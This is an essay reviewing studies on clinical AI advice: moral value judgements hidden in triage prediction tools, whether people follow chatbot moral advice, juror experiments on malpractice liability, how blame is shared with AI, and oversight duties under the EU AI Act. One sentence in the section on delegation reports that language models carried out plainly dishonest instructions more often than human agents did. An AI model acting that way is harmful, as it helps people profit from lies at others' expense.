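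Real triage rules contain different value judgements. New York State's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in a pandemic based priority on whether patients were likely to survive their immediate illness. A 2020 framework by Douglas White and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh also gave lower priority to people whose other diseases were likely to kill them within a few years.

Value judgements can also enter a prediction through the records behind it. Suppose 50 of every 100 patients with a certain disability would survive with full treatment, but doctors used to withdraw treatment early from 20 of those 50, who then died. The records would show a survival rate of 30%. A tool trained on those records would give future patients with that disability a low score, partly because earlier doctors thought such patients' lives were less worth saving. A clinician would see the low chance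 of survival but couldn't tell from the score that this judgement had contributed to it.

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, separate facts from values with three questions from the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They accept that AI can help answer the second question but argue that only a clinician who understands the patient's values and circumstances can answer the third.

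The bed example shows why this division is hard to maintain. Whoever chose which outcome the tool predicts has already partly decided what should be done. Pellegrino's questions also suit a doctor serving one patient better than a doctor choosing between two. In a shortage, there is a good case for a rule that the hospital debates and publishes in advance, because it protects patients from favouritism and spares an exhausted doctor from inventing a policy at night. But the people who approve the rule should know that they are making a moral choice, and should not leave it to the software's supplier.

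Some of the German trainees had similar worries. Several thought an AI should not make decisions about values or a patient's existence, and one feared that a system built to save resources would limit care for whole groups of patients.

### Whether people follow a machine's moral advice

Many people share the trainees' reluctance. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested it in nine studies, reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Participants read about moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, and judged whether a machine or a person should make them. They objected to the machine, even when its decision had turned out well. The researchers attribute this partly to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advising a human seemed to reduce the aversion, though it was hard to eliminate.

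Someone who thinks a machine should not choose between two patients may still think so after learning that its survival estimates are excellent.

Machines can still influence the moral judgments of people who object to machines making moral decisions. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. The researchers then gave 767 Americans one of these answers, followed by a dilemma in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley was to cause one person's death.

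People who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to find it acceptable than people who had read an argument against it, even when they knew that the advice came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice. Many of them must have been unaware of its influence or unwilling to admit it, so asking clinicians whether a tool affects their moral choices would probably not reveal much. The dilemma was imaginary, and people may hold firmer views about decisions they face at work.

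People may also use a machine to avoid making a moral choice explicitly. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Nature, 2025). In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

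Other participants delegated the reporting to a machine. When they had to give it explicit rules for what to report, about 75% remained honest. When they instead set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% did. Choosing "profit" produces the same lies as telling the machine to report a six every time, but the person doesn't have to state the lie explicitly. In related studies, language models carried out plainly dishonest instructions more often than human agents did.

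A hospital manager could do something similar without dishonest intent. Few managers would write a rule that refuses intensive care to frail old people, but one who asks for software that maximizes survivors per day of bed use might get much the same result, because frail patients often need longer stays. This is only an analogy, since the experiments were about small sums of money, but it is a reason for hospitals to examine whom a goal would exclude before adopting it.

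All three groups of researchers recruited members of the public, so their results don't show how intensive-care doctors or transplant teams would respond to a score when choosing between patients. The experiments on treatment advice don't show this either, because they measured over-reliance by comparing decisions with a known right answer, and the choice between these two patients doesn't have one.

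Researchers could still test whether a tool changes such choices. They could ask doctors to allocate the bed in a series of cases like this one, randomly showing some doctors each patient's chance of survival with the bed and others how much the bed would raise that chance. All the doctors would also have enough information to work out the other figure. If those who saw the first figure mostly chose the woman and those who saw the second mostly chose the man, the hospital's choice of display would be affecting who gets the bed. Researchers could also ask the doctors beforehand which principle they considered fairest, to see how many then chose against their own view.

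## How observers, juries and law assign blame

When a patient comes to harm after a doctor has consulted an algorithmic tool, relatives, managers and sometimes a court will judge her decision knowing how it turned out. She had to decide before she knew whether the tool was right. They may blame her for deferring to a machine if she followed bad advice, or for ignoring a warning if she rejected good advice.

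Clinicians can face legal risk whether they follow AI advice or reject it. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the clinician responsible for the final decision when AI only gives advice, so carelessly following a flawed recommendation could lead to a malpractice suit. But as accurate tools become normal practice, a doctor who ignores one could also be negligent. Physicians interviewed about psychiatric care for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about both flawed recommendations and departing from the tool. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

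### Four predictions about jurors

In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen warned that malpractice law could discourage doctors from following personalized AI advice, because courts tend to protect doctors who give standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer compared this prediction with three others in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

In one study, about 2,000 American adults each read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a dose five times as high. The doctor either accepts the advice or rejects it and gives the other kind of treatment. In every version, the treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher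 rating means a lower risk of liability.

| What jurors might want doctors to do | Standard advice accepted | Standard advice rejected | Non-standard advice accepted | Non-standard advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | High rating | Low | High | Low |
| Follow standard care | High | Low | Low | High |
| Follow both | Highest | Lowest | Middle | Middle |
| Use their discretion | Similar | Similar | Similar | Similar |

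The last column is easy to misread. A doctor who rejects non-standard advice gives standard care, so she should be safe if jurors judge only whether her care was standard.

### How the ratings came out

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. They also gave it to 248 German physicians, who imagined being the court's expert. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinion is often decisive, whereas American juries weigh the testimony of rival experts.

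| Sample | Standard accepted | Standard rejected | Non-standard accepted | Non-standard rejected | Gain from following the AI | Gain from giving standard care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | about 6.1 | 5.79 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

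(The paper prints the physicians' third rating as 60.07 on a seven-point scale. Its confidence intervals show that this should be about 6.1.)

The last two columns are calculated from the ratings. The gain from following the AI is the average of the two "accepted" ratings minus the average of the two "rejected" ones. The gain from standard care is the average rating for the two versions in which the patient received the standard dose minus the average for the two in which she didn't.

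Both the AI's advice and standard care mattered to American adults, as the "follow both" prediction implies. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that this prediction also describes the German groups best. That is doubtful for the physicians, because the 0.2 increase in their ratings for standard care could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Their ratings fit "follow the AI" about as well, and the experiment had too few physicians, only about 60 per version, to distinguish the two predictions.

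The researchers also report that accepting and rejecting non-standard advice were statistically equivalent in all three of their samples. Their test treats two ratings as equivalent if they differ by less than half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), which is about 0.8 points in the American sample. That is a wide margin, larger than the study's main result, which was the same Americans' 0.71-point preference for accepting standard advice over rejecting it.

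For the Americans, the data are more precise than the equivalence margin suggests. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.10 points in favour of rejecting non-standard advice to 0.36 in favour of accepting it, so any difference is probably small. For the physicians, it runs from 0.12 in favour of rejecting to 0.67 in favour of accepting, so a real preference is possible. In the 2020 experiment, participants rated accepting non-standard advice significantly higher than rejecting it, but the difference was small enough to pass the equivalence test.

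The direction of the American results is more certain than their size. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies also recruited participants through different companies and worded the question slightly differently. The later study excluded about half of its American participants because they didn't finish or failed attention checks.

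Ratings also differ from verdicts. Every average in the replication was above the middle of the scale, so the typical participant thought the doctor's decision fairly reasonable whatever she did. Real jurors would hear experts and argue with each other. Groups that discussed a risk tool's predictions about defendants agreed with it more than individuals did, so deliberation might strengthen a preference for following AI.

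Nor do these results mean that a doctor reduces her legal risk by accepting every recommendation. As Tobia and colleagues point out, the experiment starts after the harm has happened:

risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of liability if harm occurs

Suppose a doctor has good reason to think that following a tool's advice would harm 10% of patients like this one, and that rejecting it would harm 4%. If jurors would find her liable in 40% of the cases where following the advice led to harm, and in 60% of those where rejecting it did, her risk of being found liable is 4% if she follows it and 2.4% if she rejects it. Rejecting the advice is then safer for both her and the patient.

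### A bleed that the software found

In a second set of experiments, more than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the study, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in NEJM AI. Participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and another who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. Some versions of each story had no AI. In the others, the AI either found the problem or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

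In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so participants evidently used the AI's answer to judge how avoidable the mistake was.

That is partly sensible, since a correct flag is some evidence that the bleed was visible. But the strength of that evidence depends on how many of the tool's flags are false. If an AI flags 100 scans and only 20 show a bleed, a radiologist who dismisses a flag after looking carefully will usually be right, but only the wrong dismissals reach a court. Bernstein thinks people treat AI as "magic" and forget that it makes errors.

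When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants its false omission rate (the share of its negative results that are wrong) reduced the proportion who sided with the patient from a half to a third. If that rate is low, jurors may infer that this bleed was unusually hard to see. Bernstein says that people who know an AI makes mistakes are also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

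In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had rejected an AI's correct flag. When she had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When she had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did, a difference of 22 points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the earlier experiment used the same case, so the 52.9% can be compared with the 56% who sided with the patient when there was no AI. Reading the scan twice seems to have removed most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI.

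This helps the radiologist more clearly than it helps the patient, who suffers the same brain damage in both versions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing an AI's output did no better in the end than those who saw it first. Two readings also take more time, and Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* says practices will have to weigh this, since many adopt AI to work faster.

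In all these versions the radiologist missed something. Jurors never judged a radiologist who accepted a false flag and exposed a patient to needless treatment, so the results measure blame for missing a problem but not for deferring to the AI. The chemotherapy experiments cover both, and people in them were more forgiving of a doctor who had followed the AI. A dismissed flag may also be easier to prove than a careless agreement. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the images, where a patient's lawyer could find them.

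### When the software takes some of the blame

Jurors in these cases could blame only the doctor, but people outside court can blame the software, and managers sometimes encourage them to. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave early COVID-19 vaccine doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, many of whom were treating infected patients. Its leaders apologized and blamed a "very complex" algorithm.

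*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used this incident and four others to study whom people blame when software does something wrong. In the first study, 180 people each read three of the stories and divided responsibility between the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 40% to the programmers, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who thought the AI could plan, intend or feel held it more responsible. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3.0 points less for the company.

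Some of that trade-off comes from the method, because when shares must add up to 100%, one party's share can rise only if another's falls. The correlation also can't show that seeing a mind in the software causes people to blame it. Joo therefore ran two experiments that varied how human the AI seemed. In one, the vaccine software was presented as "Tay", a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. She concludes from the three studies that people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it. A hospital that gives its sepsis model a first name and a friendly voice might therefore unintentionally shift some of the blame for its own choices onto the model.

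People can blame software even when it has no personality and only helps someone notice something. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people to judge a driver whose car had an AI system that warned of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the AI system on a scale from −100 to 100.

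When the car crashed, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and the assistant's responsibility 47 points higher. They still rated the driver 68 points above the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, they gave the two about equal credit. Whether the warning came as speech or vibration made no difference. Participants described the assistant as a tool even while holding it responsible.

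The researchers argue that this sharing depends on the AI label, because their main statistical model found no significant effect in a follow-up with 194 people and an ordinary warning device. That conclusion is shaky because the driver's rating still fell by an average of 17 points, with a confidence interval (6 to 29) that excludes zero. Participants didn't shift the responsibility that the driver lost onto the ordinary device, so the label may matter more for blaming the device than for excusing the driver.

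A preprint, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. Across its four studies, about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did this even when they imagined themselves as that human.

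The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. The driver with an AI assistant was blamed less than a driver whose assistant was inactive, while the banker with an AI colleague was blamed more than a banker with a human one. An AI apparently absorbs some blame, but less than a person in the same role would. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing the AI as less free to act on its own, and found that beliefs about its mind did not explain the effect. They did not preregister their four studies, all of which used bank loans, so we don't yet know whether a doctor who consults a chatbot instead of a senior colleague would also be blamed more.

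### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened. The term comes from the front of a car, which is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology.

One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the reading the operators relied on indicated too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. But early newspaper headlines blamed "human error", and a presidential commission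 wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if not for human failures.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public story left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a related worry in medicine, that clinicians become "liability sinks". One reason is that the person closest to the accident is often the easiest to sue.

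The experiments only partly support this idea. The lending studies fit it best, since people shifted responsibility towards the human without any evidence against her. The driving study fits less well because adding an AI reduced the driver's blame, although the driver still kept most of it.

Other findings point the opposite way. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), people who had delegated a task that went badly got a milder judgement if a machine had failed than if a person had. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about drivers whose mistakes caused crashes and blamed machine drivers more than human ones. (That second result is weaker evidence against Elish, because it compares a machine at the wheel with a person at the wheel, and nobody is sitting beside the machine to absorb the blame.)

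The radiologist who rejects a correct flag may not be another crumple zone. She saw the scan and the warning and was free to act on it, so some of the blame may be fair. Elish's claim is about blame that exceeds a person's control. To test it, researchers would have to vary that control, for instance by giving the radiologist ten minutes for the scan in one version and 30 seconds in another. If jurors blamed her equally in both, that would be strong evidence for a crumple zone. The experiments described here varied what the software did or who the partner was, but kept the human's control much the same.

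They also gave everyone a short, neutral account. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, early coverage drew on press releases from the plant's management and the authorities. The crumple zone may therefore depend more on who describes the accident first than on how people reason about blame.

### Whether expected blame makes doctors defer

A doctor who expects jurors to punish her more for rejecting AI advice than for following it has a reason to follow advice she doubts. If she expects them to punish her more for following it, she has a reason to reject advice that is probably right.

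A mathematical model shows how much depends on the details. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, considers a physician who can either confirm an AI's diagnosis quickly or make her own. In the paper's example, quick confirmation is wrong in 10% of cases and careful independent work in 5%. An error costs 2,000, and working independently costs her an extra 60 in effort. If she bears a share θ of the loss from errors, she works independently when

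θ × 2,000 × (0.10 − 0.05) > 60

which means when her share is above 60%. So in this model, more liability makes physicians defer less.

The result assumes that she is more accurate on her own and that she bears the same share of the loss whichever method she uses. The juror experiments cast doubt on the second assumption. Suppose she bears 60% of the loss after following the AI but 80% after relying on her own judgement. Following the AI then costs her 0.6 × 0.10 × 2,000 = 120 on average, and working independently costs 60 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 140. She therefore follows the AI, although this doubles the number of errors. If she bore 80% in both cases, following the AI would cost 160 and she would work independently.

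It is plausible that doctors who expect blame will defer to algorithmic advice, but none of these studies measured this directly. Xiao reports no data on physicians' choices, the juror studies measured reactions to fictional doctors, and the interviews on psychiatric care recorded worries without linking them to treatment decisions. The accountability experiments in the previous section come closer, but their participants had to answer to a researcher rather than fear a lawsuit.

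Doctors would also have to guess correctly what jurors think, and in 2019 even legal scholars expected juries to favour standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that legal norms may instead reach doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. An experiment could test whether expected blame affects doctors directly by telling a random half of a group about the juror findings, then giving all of them the same mixture of right and wrong advice. If the informed doctors followed more of the wrong advice, expected blame would be causing harm.

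### Compensation and the duty to oversee

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who sees a patient with chest pain. Her department tells her to use an AI system that she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system gives a 76% chance of condition A, which fits the symptoms, so she treats the patient for A. The patient actually has condition E, for which that treatment is dangerous.

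Under the usual principles, she is negligent if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. But her hospital told her to trust the system and gave her little time, and overruling it may have felt like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. The AI may not have been at fault either. If its probabilities are accurate, 24 of every 100 such patients have something other than A, and a court would see only one of those 24.

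The patient also has to decide whom to sue. In England, they could sue the hospital trust, either as the doctor's employer or for failing to provide a safe system of care, or they could sue the developer. Radiologists also disagree about who should be responsible for such errors. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

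Holm and colleagues argue that this strengthens the case for no-fault compensation. In New Zealand, which has had such a scheme since 1974, patients with an unexpected treatment injury receive payments without having to prove fault, but they can't sue for damages. A scheme like this would spare the junior doctor a trial and the patient a search for the right defendant. The usual objections are that it costs more, because more patients qualify, and that staff and hospitals may be less careful without the threat of a lawsuit. The hospital would also still need to find out why the error happened, because a no-fault scheme only settles who pays.

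Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can supervise them. These systems include medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

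*Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* warns that a duty to monitor AI puts physicians in a difficult position, because they can hardly recognize errors in a system whose reasoning they can't follow. This worry is fair for a risk score that nobody can check at the bedside, but it goes too far when the patient's condition plainly contradicts the advice. The paper also notes that medicine has not yet developed professional standards for using AI, so a court has little to compare a doctor's conduct with.

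Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of Article 14's protections, since a warning alone did not prevent many of the errors in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. The power to override a tool is more useful, as long as the hospital gives doctors enough time to work out when to override it.
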